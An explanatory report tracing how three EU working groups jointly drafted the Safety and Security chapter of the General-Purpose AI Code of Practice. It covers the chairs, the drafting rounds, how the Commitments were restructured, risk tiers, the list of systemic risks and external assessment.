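# How three working groups jointly drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

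## The three groups, their chairs and the drafting procedure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission's official web page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes them as "separately authored". Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Nine of them, the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups, are named on the Safety and Security chapter.

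### What the chapter is for

The first two chapters help every provider of a general-purpose model to meet Article 53 of the AI Act, which deals with documentation and copyright. The Safety and Security chapter helps providers of models "with systemic risk" to meet four additional duties under Article 55. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) summarises them. (The AI Office is the Commission body that organised the drafting and oversees providers of general-purpose models.) A provider must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. It must track and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

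Signing the Code creates no new legal duties. The European Commission describes the Code as guidance for meeting duties that the Act already imposes, and a provider that declines to sign has to meet them by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final text of the chapter, states at the outset that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories gain a simpler procedure, since the Commission then concentrates on whether they keep to the Code.

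Few companies fall under Article 55 because the Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach or its effects on areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. A harm that an ordinary model could cause just as easily is therefore not a systemic risk, however severe it is. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

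The nine drafters' joint statement of July 2025 prefaces *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. In it, they urged the Commission to raise the compute threshold or supplement it with other criteria. The threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They said they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations, and they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the sort of model they had in mind.

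### How the AI Office divided the work

Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of a code, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Office at first leaned towards a closed process. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, it opened up the drafting after public and political pressure, and even appointed independent experts as chairs.

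The AI Office set out four working groups in its call for participants on 30 July 2024. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, so it plays little part in this report. Working Group 2 was to detail a taxonomy of systemic risks, based on a proposal by the AI Office, and work out technical methods for assessing those risks, including model evaluation and adversarial testing. Working Group 3 was to cover technical risk mitigation, including cybersecurity. Working Group 4 was to cover providers' internal policies and procedures for managing risk, as well as the tracking and reporting of serious incidents.

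This division only partly follows the duties in Article 55. Evaluation, cybersecurity and incident reporting each went to a single group. RGPD's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks as one point, but the AI Office split it, giving assessment to Working Group 2 and mitigation to Working Group 3. Most of Working Group 4's remit matches no separate duty in Article 55. Internal policies are a means of carrying out the same general duty that the other two groups already shared, so some overlap was more or less built into the division.

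The names of the groups shifted during the first months.

| | Working Group 2 | Working Group 3 | Working Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, July 2024 | Risk identification and assessment measures for systemic risks | Risk mitigation measures for systemic risks | Internal risk management and governance for general-purpose AI model providers |
| Announcement of the chairs, September 2024 | Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations | Technical risk mitigation | Internal risk management and governance of general-purpose AI providers |
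| First draft, November 2024 | Risk identification and assessment for systemic risk | Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk | Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk |
| Second and third drafts | Risk assessment for systemic risk | Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk | Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk |

Working Group 4's name is the only one that was changed rather than just shortened. The old name referred to how a company runs itself, while the new one presents governance as a second kind of mitigation alongside technical mitigation. The chairs and vice-chairs used the new name without comment in their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The substance seems to have changed less than the name, since incident reporting was still under the governance heading in that draft.

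### The nine chairs and vice-chairs

The AI Office announced its appointments in time for the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The appointees' biographies are still available in a repost of the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*.

Matthias Samwald, who chaired Working Group 2, is an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna. He works on AI for science and medicine and on making such systems safe and reliable. One of his vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she studied standards for frontier AI. The other, Alexander Zacherl, is a systems designer who had helped build the team for evaluating autonomous systems at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

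Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, chaired Working Group 3. One vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, runs the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit for AI policy, and was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a doctoral researcher at Cambridge who had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute while advising a British minister.

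Marietje Schaake, the chair of Working Group 4, was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, where she worked on technology policy, and later became a fellow at Stanford. Vice-chair Anka Reuel was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, focusing on technical AI governance. The other vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, researches AI regulation and the governance of computing power, and had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office.

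The announcement mentions no legal training for any of the nine leaders of the systemic-risk groups, whereas two of Working Group 1's four leaders were law professors. Because the job was to turn a statute into working rules, the systemic-risk groups presumably relied more on outside legal advice, although the drafts do not record how much they used.

Candidates had to show expertise in the topics of at least one group, an ability to manage many varied stakeholders, and independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The Office also looked for a spread of countries and a balance of men and women. The work was unpaid, and the Office warned applicants in its call to expect weekly commitments and periods of intensive work between September 2024 and April 2025.

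### One drafting round, and the two after it

The AI Office first ran an open consultation, which closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people then attended the opening plenary. On 23 October the chairs met model providers for the first time, at a workshop announced in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The plan was for Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 to meet the providers in a joint session and for Working Group 1 to meet them separately, three weeks before the first draft appeared.

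The first full round began on 14 November 2024, when the Commission published that draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gives a tight timetable, with working group meetings from 18 to 21 November, a plenary on 22 November and written comments due by 28 November. At the meetings, participants could give spoken feedback and question the chairs, who also polled them interactively. A parallel written survey received 354 submissions. Providers also had separate workshops, with minutes for all plenary participants.

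The chairs and vice-chairs next met with public bodies, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). On 27 November they presented the draft to a steering group of the AI Board, on which the 27 member states sit. They outlined their work to the Board itself on 10 December and appeared before the European Parliament's joint working group on the AI Act the next day. The second draft followed on 19 December.

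That left three weeks between the close of written comments and the new text. In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned readers not to assume that an unchanged passage was settled, because they might not have got to it yet. A rule that stayed the same from November to December may therefore have survived for lack of time.

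| Text | Published | Written comments due | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | see below |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none | none |

The second round followed the same pattern, with each working group meeting on a separate day in the week of 13 January 2025. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the draft, reports that the chairs wanted more time to reflect the feedback and make the text legally robust. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI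 Code of Practice published* (2025) notes that the chairs also planned extra workshops for the last round, with civil society organisations and with downstream companies, which build products on other people's models.

The final Code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline. The obligations it was meant to explain began to apply on 2 August. According to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the Code's adequacy on 1 August.

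In a closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 written responses "across three drafting iterations". The AI Office does not make clear whether the responses include those to the 2024 consultation. If they do, the third draft drew roughly 480 responses; if they cover only the three drafts, it drew more than 900, well over the first two combined.

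### Who decided what

Formally, participants commented, and the chairs and vice-chairs drafted. In the second draft, the chairs described the AI Office's part as "organisational support and legal advice". That line is missing from the matching list in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Office may not have stepped back, though, because on its process page of the same month, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it still claimed a "pivotal role" in facilitating the work, coordinating discussions and documenting the results.

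The Office also chose the drafters, set the remits and supplied the starting proposal for the list of risks. At the end, it assessed with the AI Board whether the Code was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so the experts were drafting for an office that could reject their work. These powers gave the Office influence over the Code, but they do not show that it dictated any passage.

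Within those limits, the experts had considerable discretion. Under the call, they had to synthesise submissions, and the final text was meant to reflect these "as far as possible", but they still had to choose between submissions that conflicted. Shortly before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer (2024) wrote in a Euronews opinion piece that they expected the chairs' expertise and vision to be crucial. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, later called the process "highly expert-driven" in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) and counted that as a reason for its success.

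How the three groups worked with one another is much harder to establish. The call is the nearest thing to official terms of reference for the chairs. It covers agendas, moderation, progress reports and drafting, but contains no procedure for settling disagreements between groups. It did provide for one chair with a "central coordination role", who would keep the text coherent and consolidate drafts across all the groups in close cooperation with the AI Office. But neither the September announcement nor the signature pages of the three drafts give anyone that title. The Office may have dropped the idea, or someone may have done the job without the title.

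The chairs' statements give little detail about how the groups worked together. In all three drafts they wrote that the groups were "working in close collaboration", and in the third they referred to taking time to "coordinate and discuss key questions within Working Groups", which is about discussion inside each group. In their joint statement of July 2025 they mention difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints, but not who argued for what or how often the nine met. The cover of the final chapter lists a working group number beside each chair's name, but none of the Commitments has a name attached.

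## From three blocks of rules to one chapter, draft by draft

The first draft contained 17 top-level rules for models with systemic risk. That number rose to 19 in the second draft, then fell to 16 in the third and 10 in the final chapter. The drafters first called these rules Measures. From the second draft on, they called them Commitments, meaning promises by a Signatory (a provider that signs the Code), and used "Measure" for a specific step under a Commitment.

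| Position in the text | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part, before the blocks | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Risk assessment block | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Technical risk mitigation block | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Governance risk mitigation block | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 16, in one list | 10, in one list |

The totals overstate how much the drafters cut, since most of the rules that lost their own number survived under another one.

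### Three blocks, one signature

In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the three block headings match the remits of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4. Before these blocks, Measure 6 lists systemic risks in a taxonomy, and Measure 7 requires a Safety and Security Framework, a provider's standing document on how it assesses, mitigates and governs systemic risk across its models.

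The nine Chairs and Vice-Chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 took joint responsibility for all three blocks from the start by signing an explanatory box above the Framework rule and the blocks, although the headings alone could suggest that each group wrote its own part and somebody merged them later. They used the box for points that concerned every block, such as their assumption that the rules would apply to only a few providers. They signed a similar box in the second draft, adding that they had looked for compromises between the feedback of providers, civil society and others. Neither box mentions compromises between the groups, and the joint signatures do not show that all nine worked on every line.

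The joint signature first covered the list of systemic risks in the second draft, one draft later than the rest. In the first draft, the list had its own section before the signed box. The feedback form for that draft, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), labels this section "Working Group 2" and the section with the three blocks "Working Groups 2/3/4". In the second draft, the list became Commitment 3, below the box, and the drafters merged its introductory clauses into the preamble for all the systemic-risk rules.

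### Rules that moved to the front

In the second draft, at least one rule from each block moved to the shared part. The technical block's Measure 13, the "Safety and Security Report", became Commitment 5, the Model Report. This is the document a provider sends the AI Office about one model's risks, mitigations and release decision. The technical block had been an odd place for it, because the report had to document Measures 8 to 12, four of which were in the risk assessment block. As Commitment 5, it also had to include reports from external assessors, whose role came under governance, so it drew on all three blocks.

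The drafters attached notes on their changes to most Commitments in the second draft. According to the note on Model Reports, they chose the new name to stress that each report covers a single model. They wrote that they had also dropped a rule that the AI Office must receive the same report that the company used for its own decisions, because respondents had objected that legal departments might then insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. They gave no reason in the note for the move to the front.

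The rule on when to assess a model moved out of the risk assessment block, which was Working Group 2's area. It had been Measure 11, which required providers to assess risks and collect evidence throughout a model's life. When it became Commitment 6, it also covered mitigation, which was Working Group 3's area, so a provider had to keep up its security mitigations even after withdrawing a model from the market.

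The drafters moved a smaller rule, on preparing responses to serious incidents, from the governance block into the Framework Commitment after some respondents suggested it would fit better elsewhere. They also moved the rules on risk tiers, the predefined levels of risk that determine which mitigations a model needs, into that Commitment.

Despite these moves, the number of rules in each block stayed the same. A new Commitment on risk evaluation took the place of the lifecycle rule in the assessment block. In the technical block, the drafters split the single Measure on mitigations into two Commitments. One covered safety mitigations, which limit harmful behaviour or use of a model, and the other covered security mitigations, which prevent theft of the model or unauthorised access to it.

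The second draft included an optional outline for a provider's Framework, with sections on risk tiers, risk assessment, technical mitigations, development and deployment decisions, and governance. A provider that followed it would have reproduced most of the working groups' division of labour in its own policy.

### How well the parts fitted

In their opening statement to the second draft, published with it by the European Commission, the chairs wrote that they had spent their time mainly on refining the rules rather than on making the parts "seamlessly fit together". In a note on the documentation rules, they admitted that they might have "double counted in places or missed something" and asked readers to tell them.

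Some of the cross-references give a Commitment number that is one too low. The Commitment on Model Reports requires a provider to explain departures from scientific rigour in line with Measure 9.3, and decisions not to share evaluation details in line with Measure 9.8. Commitment 9 has no Measures, and the matching rules are Measures 10.3 and 10.8. The Measure on risk tiers refers to Commitment 6 for the identification of risks, which is Commitment 7.

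All three references are too low by one. This would happen if someone wrote these passages while the lifecycle rule was still at the end of the risk assessment block, as in the first draft. Moving it to the front would have raised the number of every other rule in that block by one. If that is the explanation, the drafters were still rearranging the shared part after they had written much of the detail.

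### The performance indicators

The drafters planned to add key performance indicators (KPIs) as a third layer below Commitments and Measures, to track whether a provider was meeting a Measure. The first draft had none for systemic risk. The second had 49, not counting one that appears twice, with 8 in the shared part, 16 in the risk assessment block, 2 in the technical block and 23 in the governance block.

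This layer differs greatly between the blocks. Every indicator in the risk assessment block has a numerical target. Larger providers, for example, were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. For tests at the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's full abilities were to reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. None of the governance indicators has a percentage target. Most measure whether something exists or happens on time, such as whether a larger company has a chief risk officer or whether outside assessors get access within 30 days of a request.

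The chairs had described the indicators as preliminary and asked for comments on them. In the third draft they removed all the indicators and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final Code. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, but did not explain the choice. Whether or not the chairs intended it, this removed the part of the text where the blocks differed most in style.

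It also removed some precision. In the second draft, the Measure on drawing out a model's abilities committed providers to "roughly matching", when they tested for the most severe risks, the effort they put into their leading non-safety projects, but only the indicator set how close the match had to be.

### One list of sixteen

The chairs listed streamlining the structure first among their priorities for the third draft. The main document, which the European Commission published in March 2025, lists the 16 systemic-risk Commitments in a single numbered sequence, without block headings. The detailed Measures are in a separate Safety and Security file. The chairs now used "Safety & Security Section" to refer to the combined work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4.

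Three changes account for the drop from 19 Commitments to 16. The list of systemic risks stopped being a Commitment. Evidence collection, which had 12 Measures in the second draft, became part of risk analysis. Commitment II.5 combined the decision whether to go ahead with a model and the rule on whether its risks are acceptable.

That last merger combined commitments from two groups. In the second draft, Commitment 9, in the risk assessment block, covered comparing a model's risks with the predefined tiers, while Commitment 13, in the technical block, covered the decision to develop or release the model. A provider therefore had to read two blocks to learn what followed from an unacceptable result. Commitment II.5 covers both the comparison and the decision.

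The old three-part division is still easy to recognise. Commitments II.3 to II.5 deal with risk assessment, II.6 and II.7 with technical mitigations, and II.9 to II.16 with the eight governance subjects. Model Reports, which had been at the front for one draft, moved back to follow the mitigations as II.8. The Framework under Commitment II.1 also reflected the division, as it had to cover "systemic risk assessment, systemic risk mitigation, and governance risk mitigation measures". The chairs wrote that the text did not yet have the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version.

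### From sixteen to ten

Most of the remaining reduction came from governance, where eight Commitments became three, covering systemic risk responsibility, serious incidents, and documentation and transparency. The only other reduction came from the lifecycle rule, which became part of the Measure on implementing the Framework.

The drafters merged two governance Commitments, documentation for the AI Office and transparency towards the public, which had been separate since the first draft. In the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they are two Measures under Commitment 10. The chairs had already said in a November 2024 note that they meant to combine overlapping documentation requirements, although they were then referring to the technical documentation that all providers must keep.

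The final chapter, by contrast, splits up the notification duties. In the second draft, one Commitment covered notifying the AI Office of a new model, a changed Framework, an assessment of that Framework and a Model Report. In the final chapter, the duty to submit the Framework is a Measure under the Framework Commitment, and the duty to submit a Model Report is one under the Model Report Commitment. The Framework Commitment, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires a provider to create, implement and update its Framework. Updating now includes checking whether the Framework is adequate, which used to be a separate Commitment.

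This arrangement is easier to use because a company preparing a Model Report finds the content and delivery rules in one place, but it makes Working Group 4's contribution harder to see. Moving a rule from a Commitment to a Measure does not by itself weaken it, since Signatories promise to carry out each Commitment as its Measures specify. External assessment and whistleblower protection also lost their separate Commitments at this stage.

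The table traces each rule through the four versions. Numbers refer to Measures in the first draft and to Commitments in the second and third. In the last column, a number with a decimal point is a Measure.

| Rule | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | 6 | 3 | no Commitment | Appendix 1 |
| Safety and Security Framework | 7 | 4 | II.1 | 1 |
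| Assessment over the model's life | 11 | 6 | II.2 | 1.2 |
| Risk identification | 8 | 7 | II.3 | 2 |
| Risk analysis | 9 | 8 | II.4 | 3 |
| Evidence collection | 10 | 10 | II.4 | 3 |
| Risk evaluation or acceptance | none | 9 | II.5 | 4 |
| Development and deployment decisions | 14 | 13 | II.5 | 4.2 |
| Safety mitigations | 12 | 11 | II.6 | 5 |
| Security mitigations | 12 | 12 | II.7 | 6 |
| Model Reports | 13 | 5 | II.8 | 7 |
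| Adequacy of the Framework | 16 | 15 | II.9 | 1.3 |
| Responsibility for systemic risk | 15 | 14 | II.10 | 8 |
| External assessment | 17 | 16 | II.11 | mainly under 3 |
| Serious incidents | 18 | 17 | II.12 | 9 |
| Whistleblower protection | 19 | 18 | II.13 | 8.3 |
| Notifications | 20 | 19 | II.14 | 1.4 and 7.7 |
| Documentation | 21 | 20 | II.15 | 10.1 |
| Public transparency | 22 | 21 | II.16 | 10.2 |

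### Why Working Group 1 ended up with two chapters

Working Group 1 produced two chapters, one on transparency and one on copyright, while three other groups jointly produced one. The two subjects still shared a preamble in the first draft, but by the third draft each had its own file, preamble and signatures. Only Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani signed the introductory note to the transparency section, which the European Commission published separately. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard signed the note to the copyright section. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) again names only Peukert and Castets-Renard on its title page.

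The two pairs could also edit in their own way. Peukert and Castets-Renard explained in their note, published by the European Commission, that when the indicators were dropped, they worked features of some of them into the Measures, such as the requirement to describe the copyright policy in a single document. They also cut the copyright Measures from eleven to six.

The chairs did not explain the different outcomes, but the reason may lie in the law. The transparency and copyright rules rest on different points of Article 53 and apply to slightly different providers, because many open-source models are exempt from the transparency rules but not from the copyright rules. A company can also write its copyright policy before finishing its technical documentation. The systemic-risk rules depend on one another much more closely. A provider must assess the risks before it can choose proportionate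 mitigations, and it needs the results of both steps to complete a Model Report.

Working Group 1's section still overlapped with the other groups' work. The transparency section's standard documentation form has extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, including some about how they evaluated and adversarially tested the model. To avoid duplication, providers can leave out details on these points that are already in the Model Report.

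## Rules that needed more than one group: risk tiers, the list of risks and external assessment

In the first draft that the European Commission published, the chairs suggested writing some rules as "if-then" requirements. If an assessment found that a model had capability X, the provider would need to have mitigations Y in place, guided by performance indicators Z.

Different groups handled the two halves of such a rule. Working Group 2 dealt with how a provider finds out whether a model has capability X, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Working Group 3 dealt with mitigations Y. Unless both groups described capabilities in the same terms, a company could not tell from a test result which mitigations it needed. Someone in the company also has to act on the result, perhaps by delaying a launch that colleagues want. Working Group 4 covered this, and Measure 15 of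 the first draft required providers to allocate responsibility and resources for systemic risk at executive and board level.

The chairs kept the principle in the second draft. In the third, they removed the phrase from the drafting principles, along with the performance indicators. The final chapter still includes the mechanism. Measure 1.1 requires a provider's Framework to describe which safety and security mitigations the provider would need once a model reaches each risk tier.

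### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Risk tiers first appeared in the risk assessment block of the first draft, where Sub-Measure 9.3 required providers to sort dangerous capabilities, propensities (a model's behavioural tendencies) and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards.

The other two blocks already relied on these tiers. In the technical block, Measure 12 required a mapping from tiers or other risk indicators to mitigations. In the governance block, Measure 17 called for independent assessment "especially for high severity tiers". Yet the chairs were still asking participants what the tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging. They also wondered whether "severity" was the right word, since the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

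The second draft made the tiers Measure 4.2, in the shared rule on the Framework, and dropped the word "severity". A provider could define the tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a combination of these, and had to justify where it set the threshold for unacceptable risk. Measure 4.3 then required the provider to describe the mitigations for each tier, or to state that none existed yet.

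In a note that the European Commission published with that draft, the chairs said they had written the risk assessment Commitments "in conjunction with" the Measure on tiers. They wanted the analysis to inform both the depth of testing and decisions on mitigations. The note is unusually direct evidence that they drafted the two parts together, although it does not identify the people involved.

The decision whether to develop or release a model stayed longer in the technical block, where the drafters had presented it as a way to deal with the risk that remains when other mitigations are insufficient. Both early drafts required a provider to set out in its Framework the conditions under which it would not proceed. Under the first draft, the provider could resume after improving its mitigations or presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The second draft removed the cost-benefit option and required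 new mitigations, followed by any assessments needed to show that the risk was below the unacceptable level.

The third draft joined this decision to the assessment in Commitment II.5, but only loosely. The European Commission's published text only required a provider to use the comparison with its "systemic risk acceptance criteria", set under Measure II.1.2, to "inform" its decision. The final Commitment 4 bases the decision on whether the risks are acceptable, and under Measure 4.2 a provider may proceed only if it has determined that they are.

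The provider still writes its own criteria, but the chapter constrains them. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A provider may use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks that the chapter names. It must explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak testing, later gains in capability and users circumventing mitigations.

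Measure 4.1 does not require different companies to use the same tiers. The second draft had asked for a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, but the final Measure omits that aim. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Common tiers would not have solved all of these problems, but they would have given the AI Office one fixed point for comparison.

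### One model through the final text

The following case is an illustration, with an invented company and invented tiers. The company's Framework has three tiers for cyber-attacks:

- Tier 1: the model helps an amateur use known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in ordinary company networks with little human help.
- Tier 3: the model does the same against well-defended critical infrastructure.

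The Measures are cited from Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), the vice-chair's unofficial web edition of the final text. The working group named at each step is the one whose remit first covered the rule, but it may not have written the final wording.

1. The company identifies the risk. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so Measure 2.1 leaves it no choice. Under Measure 2.2 it develops a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital networks. This was Working Group 2's remit.
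2. It analyses the risk. Its testers give the model tools at least as good as those the criminals could assemble, and they try to bring out its full abilities. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. This was also Working Group 2's remit, but the independent evaluators who run tests of their own came under Working Group 4.
3. It compares the results with its tiers under Measure 4.1. The model has found unknown flaws in several test networks, which puts it in Tier 2. Allowing for a safety margin, the company decides that the risk is unacceptable with the existing safeguards. Comparing risks with tiers was Working Group 2's remit.
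4. It adds mitigations under Commitments 5 and 6. For safety, it trains the model to refuse requests for attack code and limits the strongest cyber functions to vetted security firms. For security, it encrypts the model's parameters and restricts access to them, because a thief could remove the refusals. Both were Working Group 3's remit.
5. It reassesses the risk. Measure 4.2 requires another round of identification, analysis and comparison, and this time the testers try to get past the refusals. The model is still in Tier 2, but the company concludes that the mitigations have made the risk acceptable. Here, Working Group 2's methods serve to check Working Group 3's mitigations.
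6. It decides to release the model, starting with a small group of customers. The decision was originally Working Group 3's remit.
7. It sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measures 7.2 to 7.4 require its reasons for accepting the risk, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, its test results and mitigations, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Reporting was also in Working Group 3's block at first.
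8. It can show who was responsible. In this company, the head of product manages the risk, while a chief risk officer with no role in product development supports and monitors that work. A board committee oversees them both, and the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the process is adequate. These roles follow Measure 8.1, which came from Working Group 4's remit.

In practice, the last step comes first, because the Framework must describe these responsibilities and the company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

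Release depends on more than the model's tier. In step 5 the model's capabilities are unchanged, so the decision rests on the company's evidence that its mitigations work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the parts of the analysis as interconnected. Risk modelling should inform the design of evaluations, and monitoring after release should feed back into the analysis. An error in one step can therefore affect later steps. If the testers in step 2 had failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the company might have placed it in Tier 1 and never reached step 4.

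### Which risks every provider must assess

Working Group 2 was responsible for the list of systemic risks, but the list determined how much work the other groups' rules would create. In the second draft, each risk a provider identified needed its own tiers, with mitigations for each tier, and might also need outside assessors.

In the table, "compulsory" means a provider has to treat the risk as systemic. "Must consider" means the provider has to examine the risk but may conclude that its model does not pose it at a systemic level.

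| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Loss of control | compulsory | compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | compulsory |
| Automated AI research | compulsory | part of loss of human oversight | part of loss of control |
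| Large-scale manipulation | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | compulsory | compulsory | must consider, as a risk to non-discrimination |
| Privacy | optional | must consider | must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | open question | must consider | must consider |

The second draft was less clear than the table suggests. In its list of risks, Signatories "commit to considering" the additional risks, such as those to privacy, but in Commitment 7, on risk identification, they are only "invited to draw from" them.

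The AI Office doubted whether the list belonged in the Code. In an information box in the second draft, it pointed out that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that both the lists of risks and some of the criteria for choosing them might fit better in its own guidelines. The Office was warning the experts that a voluntary document could not settle the meaning of a legal term, but they still had a role, because the Act expects a code of practice to help establish a risk taxonomy. The list stayed in the Code as Appendix 1, but a recital makes the chapter subject to AI Office guidance on the Act.

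Discrimination was the main point of dispute. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* that the selected risks no longer included bias, discrimination or privacy. Both earlier drafts had included discrimination on the compulsory list, but neither had included privacy. CDT argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and that recital 110 names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also criticised the narrower range of risks and considered the draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first version.

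In the second draft, the chairs had published their criteria for selecting risks. A risk had to meet the Act's definition. The chairs also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Among other factors, they considered how fast the harm could spread and whether it could be reversed.

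The chairs had used the same criteria in December to put discrimination on the list, so the criteria do not fully explain why it later lost its place. A stricter reading of the Act is a more likely reason. In their joint statement of July 2025, the nine drafters urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Discrimination fits that test poorly, since much weaker models can also be biased, and the second draft had traced the risk to models' propensities rather than their capabilities.

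Both sides could therefore find support in the Act. CDT relied on the kinds of harm it covers, while the drafters relied on its requirement that the harm be specific to the most advanced models. To meet the drafters' test, a critic would have to show that these models discriminate in ways or on a scale that other models do not.

The final text gives the critics part of what they wanted. Appendix 1.1 includes fundamental rights among five broad types of risk, and providers must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination and privacy. If a provider finds that one of these is a systemic risk of its model, it must analyse and mitigate it like any other. If not, it must still describe in the Model Report how it looked for such risks, which the AI Office can then question. But the critics lost the guarantee that every provider would assess discrimination as a systemic risk.

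### External assessment

The first draft provided for outside checks in all three blocks. The risk assessment block called for qualified third parties to validate key results. The technical block included external review of a provider's safety report at higher levels of severity. The main rule, Measure 17 in the governance block, required "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment.

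In the second draft, the details of external assessment were in Commitment 16, still under governance. Someone who read only the assessment and mitigation rules could therefore have concluded that a company might do everything in-house. To prevent this, the drafters explained in recital c that Commitments 3 to 13 left outsiders' role unspecified but did not exclude them, and referred the reader to Commitment 16. Commitment 16 in turn relied on the assessment rules for the timing of tests, the choice of risks and the resources that evaluators needed.

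According to the chairs' note on this rule, some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, including mandatory external testing before deployment. Others wanted the whole Commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were still few outside assessors, that external assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might in practice become a system of prior approval.

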